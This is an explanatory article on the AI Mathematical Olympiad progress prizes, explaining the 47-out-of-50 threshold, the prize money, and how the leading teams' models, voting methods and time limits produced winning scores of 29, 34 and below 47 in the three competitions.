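# The AI Mathematical Olympiad's 47-out-of-50 prize and why no team has won it

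## The prize and its 47-out-of-50 rule

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize is a $10 million fund for openly shared AI that can reason mathematically. The algorithmic trading firm XTX Markets announced it in November 2023. The name comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which countries enter teams of six school students and each student attempts six hard problems over two days. According to AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, the fund's goal is a publicly shared model that can win an IMO gold medal.

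Half of the money is the grand prize, $5 million for the first publicly shared model to perform at gold-medal standard. The other half, up to $5 million in total, is for progress prizes, according to XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*. The firm also appointed an advisory committee to design the prizes. AIMO Prize's *Updates* list Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields medalists, among the first members, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard and Leo de Moura, the creator of the proof-checking software Lean, among a later group.

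Three progress competitions have followed on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. AIMO-1 ended in 2024, AIMO-2 in 2025 and AIMO-3 in 2026. Each offered ranking prizes to the leading teams but reserved most of its money, the overall progress prize, for the first team to answer at least 47 of 50 problems correctly. Nobody has collected it. The winners of the first two competitions scored 29 and 34. *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026), written by a participant in AIMO-3, reports that nobody reached 47 in that competition.

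### What a team submits

Each team submits a program, which Kaggle runs on fixed hardware with problems that the team has never seen. Its answers are whole numbers, submitted without proofs, and Kaggle counts how many are correct.

One of the ten sample problems for AIMO-2 concerns an island with three airlines, whose flights leave every 100, 120 and 150 days. The task is to find the longest flight-free stretch that is certain to occur, whatever the timetables, and the answer is 79 days. The organisers had promised problems that brute force would not solve, but in the forum discussion that Rute began as *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (2024), one reader objected that a computer could try every combination of timetables. Tao agreed that this was feasible, at about seven million calculations. The same reader thought that most of the other samples did need some mathematical insight first.

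Buzzard said in that discussion that AIMO can give credit for an answer without a proof because its problems are meant to have answers that are hard to find. He would still happily give zero to a student who answered a proof question with an unproved value. The range of possible answers also gives a blind guess only a one in 1,000 chance of being right in the first two competitions and one in 100,000 in the third.

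The news site AIhub described the hardware and time limits for AIMO-1, and NVIDIA's *Math Test?* gave those for AIMO-2. Nitarach (2026), who entered AIMO-3, described its hardware and time limits in *Model Capability Dominates*. The hardware is graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models.

| | AIMO-1 | AIMO-2 | AIMO-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | School competitions below the IMO | National olympiads | Up to the IMO |
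| Answers | 0 to 999 | 0 to 999 | 0 to 99,999 |
| Hardware | One P100 or two T4 GPUs | Four L4 GPUs | One H100 GPU |
| Time for 50 problems | Up to 9 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |

A five-hour limit for fifty problems allows an average of six minutes each. Nitarach adds that programs in AIMO-3 could not call outside services or use solutions computed in advance, so the whole model had to run on the one chip.

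A winner must also publish its work openly. For AIMO-1, AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize* required teams to publish their code, methodology, data and model parameters to be eligible. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. This requirement excludes commercial models that companies offer only as a service.

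People who follow mathematical AI argued over the condition from the first day. In *AI Math Olympiad Prize* (2023), a discussion Renshaw started, Jason Rute worried that a company might reach IMO gold with proprietary parts and win nothing, leaving other teams to spend the next year reproducing the result in public. Renshaw thought that would be a good outcome. Rute also worried that such a large prize would tempt teams to stop sharing partial results. Buzzard replied that researchers from the AI laboratory DeepMind had told him such secrecy was already common. The organisers later took some steps against this secrecy. AIMO-2 had an early sharing prize, which took effect when a score reached 20, and the organisers helped its winner put his system online for anyone to try. Rute noted during that competition that they also decided case by case which newly released open models teams could build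 on.

### Two leaderboards

Each competition has two hidden sets of 50 problems, one for the public leaderboard and one for the private leaderboard. *A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs* (2025), by a team that entered AIMO-2, explains that the public leaderboard lets teams follow their performance during the competition, while the private one decides the final result. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) reports that AIMO-2 had 110 problems in all, the 100 in these sets and ten that the organisers published as samples.

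The second set guards against overfitting. A team that watches its public score will keep whatever raised it, including changes that helped only by luck or only on those fifty problems. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests, uses private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit to the public ones. Luck alone can shift an AIMO score by several points. Nitarach submitted one unchanged program 21 times in AIMO-3 and got scores from 34 to 42, with a mean of 39.3, so judging the program by its best run would overrate it by almost three points.

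### Majority voting and pass@N

Scores vary partly because language models generate solutions with some randomness, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Most teams make use of this randomness through majority voting, in which the program samples many solutions to a problem and submits the most common answer.

Suppose a program makes eight attempts at a problem whose right answer is 12. Three attempts give 12, four give 20 and one gives 7. Majority voting submits 20, which is wrong. A second measure, pass@N, is the number or share of problems for which at least one of N attempts gives the right answer. This problem counts as solved under pass@8 because 12 is among the eight answers. The point lost under majority voting is a selection loss, meaning that the program found the right answer but submitted a different one.

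With more attempts, the vote would probably still be wrong. If the model gives the right answer, 12, on three attempts in eight (37.5%) over the long run, eight attempts include at least one 12 about 98% of the time (1 − 0.625⁸). But if it gives 20 half the time, a vote over hundreds of attempts will almost always return 20. Nakago shows the same effect in a simulation, where a large vote is right less often than a single guess when the right answer is in the minority. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one. The classical result behind it, Condorcet's jury theorem, guarantees success with enough voters if each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent.

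The 47-point threshold applies to the answers a program submits, one per problem. The program can make several attempts at a problem, but it has to submit a single answer with no indication of which attempt is right. Its pass@N score, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts is right, is therefore the highest score it could get by choosing among those attempts.

### The rule and the money behind it

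For AIMO-1, AIMO Prize required a score of at least 47 out of 50 on both the public and the private leaderboard, and XTX Markets repeated the condition in its April 2024 press release. This is stricter than requiring a total of at least 94 out of 100, which is how one participant interpreted it in the notes *Data Understanding* from the same month. A program that scores 50 on one set and 44 on the other has 94 points but does not qualify.

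AIMO-2 and AIMO-3 kept the threshold of 47, but it is less certain that they kept the double condition. Nakago gives the AIMO-3 requirement as 47/50 without mentioning a leaderboard, and participants' descriptions of AIMO-2 are no more specific. The difference affects how hard the prize is to win, as the arithmetic below shows.

The AIMO-1 pool was $1,048,576, with $253,952 for the top five teams and the remaining $794,624, or 76%, for the overall progress prize, which required a score of 47. A prediction-market page, *Will the AIMO Prize be claimed before the end of 2024*, relays the organisers' earlier announcement of the ranking prizes: $131,072 for first place, halving with each place to $8,192 for fifth. The overall progress prize was therefore about six times the first prize. In the first year, a top-five team below a benchmark score would receive only a quarter of its prize. Team Numina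 won AIMO-1 and received the full first prize, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024).

The organisers promised that if no team earned the reserved money, it would roll over into the next year's pool. The reserve for AIMO-2 was at least $1,589,248, exactly twice the earlier $794,624. This fits equally well with the organisers carrying the unclaimed money forward and adding the same amount again, or with them doubling everything. The first prize also doubled, to the $262,000 that XTX Markets reports for the AIMO-2 winner, and doubling the total pool and all five ranking prizes would leave the same $1,589,248. The rollover could have paid for part of the expansion, but the totals are not enough to determine how much.

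AIMO-3 makes it harder to believe that each unclaimed reserve simply rolled over with a fresh $794,624 added. No team claimed the AIMO-2 reserve, so another $794,624 would have raised it to $2,383,872, but it stayed at $1,589,248. A forum user now listed as Deleted User 968128 (2025), in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, gave that amount for 47/50 in AIMO-3 and about $270,000 for first place. The promised rollover is therefore compatible with all three reserves only if the organisers added new money after the first competition and none after the second.

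### Why 47

The organisers give no reason for the number in their announcements. The closest thing to an account of its origin is a remark Buzzard made the week of the launch, in the discussion that Renshaw started, that his understanding was that XTX Markets itself would decide what counted as partial progress. The prize of $794,624 is what remains of a pool of 128 times $8,192 after subtracting the five ranking prizes, which add up to 31 times $8,192. This explains why the prize is 97 times a power of two, a fact in which some followers of the contest have looked for a clue because 97 is also 47 plus 50.

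The purpose of the threshold can only be inferred, but its effects are easier to establish. It requires 94% accuracy, which allows three misses. It stays the same however other teams score, so a team can finish first and still fall far short. The ranking prizes go to the highest-scoring teams that year, and luck can be enough to win one. Rute recalled that an AIMO-1 entrant reached the top five by submitting someone else's published program unchanged, and then declined the money. Scoring 47 is well beyond that kind of luck. The threshold has also become harder to reach, because the problems have gone from easier school problems in 2024 to problems of up to IMO difficulty in 2026.

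A simple model shows how accurate a program has to be. Suppose that it submits the right answer to each problem with the same probability q, after any voting, and that the problems are independent of one another. The chance of at least 47 right answers is then the chance of zero, one, two or three misses:

q⁵⁰ + 50q⁴⁹(1 − q) + 1,225q⁴⁸(1 − q)² + 19,600q⁴⁷(1 − q)³

The multipliers 50, 1,225 and 19,600 are the numbers of ways the program can miss one, two or three problems. If both leaderboards count, the program has to succeed twice, so the chance is the square of this sum.

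| Accuracy per problem (q) | Average score | Chance of 47 or more on one leaderboard | Chance on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 34 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.90 | 45 | 25% | 6% |
| 0.93 | 46.5 | 53% | 28% |
| 0.94 | 47 | 65% | 42% |
| 0.945 | 47.25 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 76% | 58% |

If a thousand independent entries each had the accuracy that won AIMO-2, 34 out of 50, there would be about a 1% chance that any of them reached 47 on a single leaderboard. A program that averages 45 would still miss 47 three times out of four. To have an even chance of reaching 47 on one leaderboard, a program needs about 92.7% accuracy, and to have an even chance of doing so on both, it needs about 94.5%. The second leaderboard hardly changes the accuracy a team should aim for, but it reduces the chances of a program that is only nearly good enough, by a factor of four at 90% accuracy.

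This model ignores differences in difficulty between problems. A program that always solves the same 46 problems and never solves the other four has an average accuracy of 0.92. The formula gives it a 43% chance of reaching 47, but its real chance is zero. A program that always solves the same 47 and never the other three averages 0.94 and qualifies every time, though the formula gives it a 65% chance. Most programs solve many problems reliably, some only sometimes, and a few never, so their scores vary less from run to run than the formula implies. For a program that averages 39.3, the formula predicts a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, but Nitarach's 21 identical runs had one of 1.7. A program whose average is well below 47 is therefore even less likely to reach 47 by luck than the formula suggests.

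Independence can also fail, which tends to have the opposite effect, widening the spread of scores. In AIMO-3, Nakago explains, the problems arrived one at a time in random order, and the program had to divide its five hours without knowing which problems were still to come. A program that spends too long on a few hard problems early may run short of time for several later ones and lose points in clusters.

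A program that cannot solve four of the fifty problems can score at most 46, one point below the threshold, so the hardest few problems matter most. In December 2025, when open models had already reached 38 on the AIMO-3 leaderboard, Deleted User 968128 suspected that the organisers had made the last five to ten problems very hard.

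## The first two competitions: winning scores of 29 and 34

### AIMO-1: Numina's code-writing model

AIMO-1 ran from 1 April to 27 June 2024 and drew 1,161 teams, according to PR Newswire. Its problems were harder than those on the AMC 12, a multiple-choice test for American high-school students, and easier than those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which the best AMC 12 scorers go on to take. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

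One sample problem concerns the parabola y = kx² − 2kx + l, which crosses the line y = 4 at two points that are 6 apart. The task is to add the squares of the points' distances from the origin. The parabola is symmetric about x = 1 whatever the values of k and l, so the points are (−2, 4) and (4, 4), and the answer is 20 + 32 = 52.

The winner, Numina, is a French non-profit that entered with engineers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* describes the system. The team started with DeepSeekMath-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had already trained heavily on mathematics, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further on chosen examples, in two stages. The first stage used several hundred thousand problems, from Chinese school exercises to international olympiads, with step-by-step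 solutions. For the second, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4 solve about 60,000 problems by alternating between reasoning in words and short Python programs, and discarded the solutions with wrong answers. Training took ten hours on eight H100 GPUs.

In the competition, the program handled each problem like this:

1. It started 48 separate attempts.
2. In each attempt, the model reasoned in words until it had written a complete block of Python.
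3. The program ran the code and added the output, or the error message, to the attempt.
4. The model continued from there and could correct its code, for up to four rounds.
5. The program dropped the attempts that had produced nothing usable and took a majority vote among the rest.

Most of Numina's improvement came from letting its model run code. Its best score on the public leaderboard was 8 when it trained the model only on solutions in words, and 16 when it trained on solutions that contained a single program. With several rounds of code, one version reached 27 on the public leaderboard, and the winning entry scored 29 on the private one. Numina's model card shows the same effect on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. With 64 votes per problem, the final model solved ten, while the version that reasoned only in words solved one.

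The entry still fell 18 points short of 47. The team tried sampling more than 48 attempts and using more than four rounds of code, but neither improved the results. It also tried larger models, with 20 billion or more parameters, but they ran very slowly on two T4 GPUs and sometimes timed out for reasons the team never found. The T4 is an old chip, and several standard methods of speeding up a model do not work on it. The 7-billion-parameter model was also hard to beat because of its training in mathematics.

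The team's own tests suggest that the model was the main weakness. It solved about 60–65% of a set of recent AMC 12 problems, which are at the easy end of AIMO-1's range. At that rate, it would have scored 30 to 33 points on fifty such problems. On AIME 2024 it solved a third. A program could miss a few very hard problems and still reach the required 94%, but this one was failing on easy and hard problems alike. Numina ran out of time to give the final version a further round of training on the model's own right and wrong solutions, which the team thought might have been worth one or two more problems.

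### AIMO-2: harder problems and better open models

AIMO-2 ran from October 2024 to April 2025, and more than 2,200 teams took part. It kept AIMO-1's requirement of a score of 47 on both leaderboards, according to the official overview, which 김정은 (2024), in *[Kaggle] AI MO* copied in full.

According to the overview, the organisers had tested the national-olympiad-level problems against the open models of the time to make sure they required mathematical reasoning. The fourth of the ten sample problems shows what this could mean. It asks for a three-digit number n that divides the result of writing any other three-digit number 10²⁰²⁴ times in a row, or 10²⁰²⁴ + 2 times in a row. In the discussion that Rute started, one reader thought at first that a computer could test every three-digit n. Tao pointed out that the numbers to divide have about 10²⁰²⁴ digits, so no computer could write them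 out.

A little number theory reduces the problem to a small calculation. Writing a three-digit number repeatedly multiplies it by 1 + 1000 + 1000² + ..., with one term for each copy. Since n has to work for all the other three-digit numbers, it must divide this sum itself, for both numbers of copies. The greatest common divisor of the two numbers of copies is 2, so the greatest common divisor of the two sums is 1 + 1000 = 1001. So n divides 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, whose only three-digit divisor is 11 × 13 = 143. Code can help with the last steps, but only after the model has made this reduction.

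This was far too hard for the models that existed when the competition opened. *Towards a More Efficient Reasoning LLM* (Yoshihara, 2025), a set of slides by a member of the ninth-place team, gives approximate scores for open models that teams ran on the public leaderboard without further training.

| Open model | Available | Approximate public score |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath-7B, the AIMO-1 winner | From the start | 2 |
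| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, reasoning in words | From the start | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, with code | From the start | 8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | January 2025 | 25 to 27 |

The system that scored 29 in AIMO-1 now solved about two problems. The jump further down the table came with reasoning models, which developers train to try and check several approaches in a long chain of thought before answering. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview during the competition. DeepSeek then released R1, along with smaller models it had distilled from R1 by training them on R1's solutions.

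The top score rose as new models became available. Participants in the discussion that Rute started saw it stay at 10 for weeks, rise to 18 when QwQ was released and reach 20 the next day. Another follower of the contest noted that it rose from 25 to 27 once the organisers had allowed R1. Rute wondered whether all the major progress would come from large laboratories releasing models, with contestants only making small adjustments for the competition. He was mostly right, since an off-the-shelf model came within about ten points of the winning score, and no team's own work added as much as switching from Qwen2.5-Math to QwQ.

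The teams still had to work within the time limit. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and published tests of reasoning models usually allow about 32,000 tokens per attempt. Yoshihara estimates that with four L4 GPUs and five hours for 50 problems, a team had time for 8,000 to 16,000. Accuracy on AIME 2024 falls sharply as the limit drops from 16,000 to 8,000. His own team ran into this problem when it fine-tuned the distilled 14-billion-parameter model on very hard problems. The new version was better with unlimited tokens, but it wrote longer solutions, and its public score fell from about 25 to 24. The team then trained it to reach right answers in fewer tokens, which made it about 30% faster, and the score rose to 29.

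### How NemoSkills reached 34

The winning team, NemoSkills, consisted of seven NVIDIA researchers and engineers by NVIDIA's count. They started from Qwen2.5-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters. According to *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, the team collected 540,000 problems from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. For the competition entry, it trained the model on 2.2 million long solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written to such problems. Yoshihara quotes the team as saying the training took 48 hours on 512 H100 GPUs. That is about 300 times the GPU hours Numina had reported.

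The team next taught its model to use code. R1 and QwQ would not write programs in the middle of their reasoning, however the team worded its instructions. Another model, which had been trained only a little in long reasoning, did so, but much of its code only checked calculations it had already done. From 1.2 million of this model's solutions, the team kept 15,000, mostly those in which a program did something important that reasoning in words could not easily replace, such as an exhaustive search. It then briefly trained its own model on them.

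The team then averaged the parameters of the models from before and after this step, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. According to *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, the combined model solved 69.1% of a test set of 256 recent problems from AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament with 16 votes, against 62.9% for the version that reasoned in words and 66.8% for the one that used code. Its solutions were also about a fifth shorter than those of the code version, which mattered just as much under the time limit.

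The team also sped the model up by storing its parameters in 8 bits each instead of 16 and adding a small helper network that proposes the next three tokens for the main model to check at once. Together these changes raised the speed on four L4 GPUs from 210 tokens a second to 554, with little effect on accuracy. Storing the parameters in 4 bits was faster than using 8 bits alone, but it lowered the model's AIME 2024 score by about ten percentage points.

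The program allotted 350 seconds to each problem and, in NVIDIA's example, made 12 attempts. If the speeds are totals for all the attempts running at once, the original model could have written about 6,000 tokens per attempt in that time, and the faster one about 16,000. The mixture's average solution was 12,500 tokens long, so without the speed-ups most attempts would have run out of time before reaching an answer.

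The program also saved time on easy problems. Once four or five attempts had produced the same answer, it cancelled the others and moved on. It kept the unused time in reserve and could give a later problem up to 210 extra seconds.

The program chose its answer by majority vote. NemoSkills had also developed GenSelect, a method that trains a model to compare summaries of several solutions and pick the most promising one. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* says that the entry used GenSelect neither in training nor in the competition, since the team could not fit it into the time limit. Nitarach, however, lists it among the key innovations behind the win.

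Better selection alone would probably not have won the prize. On the team's test set, the mixture had a pass@16 of 81.3%, equivalent to between 40 and 41 problems out of 50. The test set seems to have been a fair guide to the competition, at least for this model, since 69.1% with voting is close to the 68% the entry scored on the private leaderboard. So choosing better among the attempts could have gained about half of the 13 missing points, but gaining the rest required a model that could solve more problems.

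NemoSkills had such a model before the competition ended, or at least one that did better in its own tests, but could not get a high score with it. The team suspects several causes, including that the newer models wrote about 10% more tokens, which upset how time was divided between problems. It was slow to notice this because it could submit only once a day and scores varied a great deal. The team also tried a 7-billion-parameter model, which had matched the larger one in its tests but did worse on the leaderboard. One explanation it offers is that small models fail on a few especially hard problems, which an average over hundreds of problems hides.

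### The final scores

NemoSkills won by three points. The runner-up, imagination-research, was a team from Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research that had led the public leaderboard. It also fine-tuned a distilled 14-billion-parameter model, but used pairs of solutions to teach the model to prefer correct and shorter ones.

| Team | Final place | Public leaderboard | Private leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
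| NemoSkills | 1st | 33 | 34 |
| imagination-research | 2nd | 34 | 31 |
| Fast-Math-R1-14B (Yoshihara's team) | 9th | 29 | 28 |

The public score for NemoSkills comes from the organisers, but Yoshihara reports it as 32. The teams in third, fourth and fifth place scored between 28 and 31 on the private leaderboard, and the top nine teams finished within six points of one another. Yoshihara thinks his team fell behind the leaders because it did not use code.

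### The same problems with a closed model and faster chips

In September 2025 the AIMO Prize organisers published the results of a test that helps show whether weak hardware or weak models explain these scores. OpenAI ran o3-preview, an early version of its closed reasoning model o3, on the 50 problems from AIMO-2's public leaderboard at three levels of computing power. The organisers also reported how NemoSkills' program did on the same problems with eight H100 GPUs instead of four L4s, and how many the Kaggle teams had solved between them.

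| System | Right answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| NemoSkills on four L4 GPUs | 33 |
| NemoSkills on eight H100 GPUs | 35 |
| Top five teams combined | 38 |
| o3-preview, low compute | 43 |
| o3-preview, medium compute | 46 |
| o3-preview, high compute | 47 |
| All 2,000-plus teams combined | 47 |
| o3-preview, high compute, counting second-ranked answers | 50 |

NemoSkills scored only two points higher on eight H100s than on four L4s, although the H100s have almost seven times the memory in total and are many times faster. Even that gain may be luck, because Yoshihara describes swings of about four points for the best publicly shared program, which makes a score of 35 on a single run hard to distinguish from a 33.

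The comparison is an imperfect test of hardware because NemoSkills had built its program around the L4s. A team that knew it would have eight H100s might have chosen a larger model from the outset. After the competition, NemoSkills trained a 32-billion-parameter model on its full data and compared it with the 14-billion version, using code and 64 votes. The larger model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 against 86.7%, but the two tied on AIME 2025 and on the Harvard-MIT problems. On this evidence, doubling the size of the same kind of model would probably have added a few points, fewer than the 12 needed to reach 47.

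The gain with o3-preview was much larger. At its lowest setting it scored 43, eight points more than NemoSkills did on the H100s. The top five teams had solved only 38 problems between them, so o3-preview solved at least five that none of them had. OpenAI's hardware is unknown, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from the model and how much from computing power. More computing power did help o3-preview, which scored four points higher at its highest setting than at its lowest. But the small gain for NemoSkills suggests that computing power alone would not have lifted its program to 43.

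At high compute, o3-preview ranked its candidate answers, and it missed three problems because it ranked the right answer second on each.

The combined score of 47 for all the teams is a much weaker achievement than a 47 from one program. It counts a problem as solved if any of more than 2,000 teams had the right answer, and no program could have known which team's answer to choose for each problem. Some of the right answers may also have been guesses. If 2,000 teams had each entered a random number from 0 to 999 for every problem, at least one team would have been right on about 43 of the 50. Real programs do not answer at random, and many of them ran the same few models, so the share of lucky guesses is probably much smaller. Guessing is much less of a concern for the combined score of the top five, because five teams have very few chances to guess a three-digit number. Pooling their answers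 added only four points to the 34 that imagination-research scored alone, so the leading teams were mostly missing the same problems.

o3-preview's score of 47 would not have won the prize, because the rules required open models and OpenAI had not published the model's weights. The score also covers only the public set, because the organisers did not test the model on the private one.

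## The third competition: why voting over many attempts fell short of 47

AIMO-3 ran from November 2025 to April 2026 and drew more than 4,000 teams, according to *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). Its problems ranged from national-olympiad to IMO difficulty. Each program again had five hours to run, this time on one H100 GPU, whose 80 gigabytes of memory could hold a far larger model than the 14-billion-parameter ones that led AIMO-2.

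The organisers also changed the scoring. Yoshihara (2026), in *SOTAのさらに先へ*, a talk about his new team's entry, explains that they ran each submission twice and averaged the scores. Averaging makes it harder to reach 47 through one lucky run. The team, from Sakana AI, scored 43 on the public leaderboard and 41.5 on the private one. The public scores that participants report are all whole numbers, so the organisers probably averaged only the private runs.

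### The winning score and the prize money

In April 2026, Nitarach gave 46 as the top leaderboard score. This was probably a public score, and Nakago describes a big reshuffle in the final ranking, so the eventual winner may have had a different score. The winning private score was at least 41.5, which Yoshihara's team scored, and at most 46.5, since Nakago says that nobody reached 47. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an event notice from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, lists Shuhei Kobayakawa as the author of the third-best solution but does not name the winner.

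The same notice says that the competition "awarded over $2.5M in prizes", which is hard to reconcile with an unclaimed overall progress prize. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, the Fields Model Initiative's website for a related contest, puts the year's AIMO prizes at $2.2 million. Subtracting the $1,589,248 reserved for a score of 47 leaves about $611,000. Even with the ranking prizes from the first two competitions, about $254,000 and $508,000, the total for all three years is only about $1.4 million.

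NII most likely counted the money on offer, including the unclaimed reserve and perhaps side prizes such as MathCorpus and ProofPilot. Nakago was well placed to know whether anyone had reached 47, because he was on the programme of NII's event with Simon Frieder, AIMO's main organiser. His slides have the event's date on them.

### The usual program

Nakago describes parallel attempts followed by a vote as the most common approach in AIMO-3. Nitarach's program is a typical example. It runs gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 117 billion parameters, of which it uses only about 5 billion for each token. The parameters fill about 75 of the chip's 80 gigabytes, which leaves 5 for the working memory of all the attempts in progress. For each problem, the program does the following:

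1. It divides the remaining time equally among the remaining problems.
2. It starts eight attempts with the same instructions but different random seeds.
3. In each attempt, the model can write Python, run it and continue reasoning from the output.
4. If four attempts agree on an answer greater than 1, the program cancels the rest.
5. It takes a vote in which confident attempts count for more.

The program estimates confidence from entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in the model's prediction of each next token. An attempt's weight in the vote is 1 + 1/(entropy + 0.1), so an attempt with an entropy of 0.4 has a weight of 3, and one with 0.9 has a weight of 2.

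### Nitarach's experiments

Nitarach's baseline was 21 runs of the unchanged program, which averaged 39.3 with a standard deviation of 1.7. He then varied the instructions, the model and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. His program normally uses a temperature of 1.0.

| Version | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged program | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
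| Five attempts with the usual instructions, three with others | 40 |
| Two attempts with each of four sets of instructions | 38 |
| All attempts start with small cases | 37 |
| All attempts work backwards | 39 |
| All attempts classify the problem first | 36 |
| All attempts write code first | 41, 38, 34 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 38 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 40 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 37 |
| gpt-oss-20b, eight attempts | 35, 28, 30 |
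| gpt-oss-20b, 32 attempts | 26 |

Nitarach had hoped that different instructions would lead the attempts to make different mistakes, so that wrong answers would split the vote. None of his changes to the instructions gave a reliable gain. Asking for code first scored 41 on the first run, but its mean over three runs was 37.7. He ran most of the other versions only once, and with a standard deviation of 1.7, a single run cannot reveal a one-point gain. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against a large gain than against a small one.

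His explanation for the failure is weaker than the scores themselves. He argues that attempts at this temperature already make independent mistakes, because his estimate of the correlation between them was negative in all 19 cases he could compute. If v of N attempts are right and p = v/N, his estimate is:

[v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

This simplifies to −1/(N − 1), whatever the value of v. Eight attempts always give −0.143 and sixteen always give −0.067, and he reports both values. The estimate depends only on the number of attempts, so it cannot show whether the model keeps making the same mistake.

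Changing the model had a much larger effect. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 with eight attempts per problem, about eight points below gpt-oss-120b. It did worse with 32 attempts, because each attempt had less time and the share of correct attempts fell from 61% to 52%. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Super-120B, about as large as gpt-oss-120b, scored 23 with three attempts per problem, while gpt-oss-120b scored 36 with three attempts and more elaborate instructions.

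Štefánik and colleagues give one piece of contrary evidence in a footnote, which says that a model with 8 billion parameters was among the three highest-ranked in AIMO-3. That would be surprising, given that a 20-billion-parameter model averaged 31. They may mean the ranking among small models, since their own contest has a separate track for models below 10 billion parameters.

### How the vote lost right answers

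gpt-oss-120b could find nearly all the answers if it had enough attempts. Nitarach cites an analysis by the competition's hosts, who measured its pass@20 on the private set at about 45.5 problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 43 to 48. Its pass@100 was about 49. Across the public and private sets together, only one problem defeated it every time. Nakago therefore sees the gap between pass@N and voting as the bottleneck in AIMO-3.

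In the earlier example, three of eight attempts give the right answer, 12, four give 20 and one gives 7. A simple vote selects 20, but weighting the votes by confidence can select 12 if the three attempts that gave it have higher confidence. If those three each have a weight of 3 and the four that gave 20 each have a weight of 2, the right answer wins by 9 to 8.

But the program stops as soon as four attempts agree. If the four wrong attempts finish before the last of the three right ones, the count is 8 to 6 and the program submits the wrong answer, 20. Weighting can also hurt, because a model is sometimes more confident in a wrong answer.

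Nitarach puts the selection loss at six points, which he gives as the difference between his best score of 42 and the pass@20 of 45.5, but that difference is 3.5. Six is closer to the 6.2-point gap between 45.5 and his mean of 39.3. Neither gap measures selection loss accurately, because his scores seem to come from the public set and the hosts' pass@20 comes from the private one. Pass@20 also allows 20 attempts, while his program made at most eight, so some of the correct answers it missed may never have appeared among its attempts.

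Yoshihara's team made a cleaner comparison by using the same problems for every measure. The team assembled 285 competition problems with whole-number answers and tested gpt-oss-120b with code. The last column shows the results scaled to a set of fifty problems.

| Measure | Share of problems | Out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on average | 72.6% | 36 |
| Majority vote of eight | 77.9% | 39 |
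| At least one right answer in 16 attempts | 92.3% | 46 |

Voting solved fewer than three more problems in fifty than a single attempt did. On about seven others, at least one of 16 attempts found the right answer, but a vote over eight attempts did not produce it. In AIMO-2, the winning model would have scored only 40 or 41 on its team's own test even if the right answer had been chosen every time one of 16 attempts found it. A year later, better open models had raised that maximum to just below 47.

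Even perfect selection would therefore not have guaranteed a score of 47. With 20 attempts per problem, the hosts' central estimate is 1.5 points below that, and eight attempts would produce correct answers to fewer problems. Raising the ceiling to 49, which would leave room for two selection errors, takes 100 attempts per problem, about twelve times as many as the usual program made in its five hours.

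### Time, luck and the odds of 47

Because a program could not see the problems ahead, their random order affected how much time it gave to each. Nitarach's program started with an allowance of 342 seconds per problem. A hard problem would get that much if it came first, but 584 seconds if it came after 25 easy problems that took 100 seconds each.

Other teams allowed more time for hard problems. Onur Fidaner's program could spend up to 900 seconds on one problem as long as it kept 300 in reserve for each later one. Fifty problems at 300 seconds each would leave 3,000 seconds of the five hours to spare, and five hard problems at the start, taking 900 seconds each, would use up that surplus.

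Nakago distinguishes conservative programs from aggressive ones, which have a lower average and a larger spread. In the luckiest case, a program settles the easy problems in a few attempts, spends its time on the medium ones, and hits on the answers to the hardest in its first few tries.

A larger spread makes an exceptional score much more likely. With Nitarach's mean of 39.3 and standard deviation of 1.7, a normal curve gives a score of 47 or more about once in 90,000 runs, counting anything above 46.5 as at least 47. The table keeps the mean at 39.3 and changes only the spread. Its last column is for the average of two runs, which has a spread smaller by a factor of √2 and can take half-point values.

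| Standard deviation of one run | 47 or more in one run | 47 or more as the average of two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 2.0 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 14 million |
| 2.5 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 3.0 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 4,500 |

Raising the standard deviation from 1.7 to 3.0 makes a score of 47 on a single run about 700 times as likely, but averaging two runs removes most of that chance. A normal curve is only a rough guide so far from the mean, though the direction of both effects is clear.

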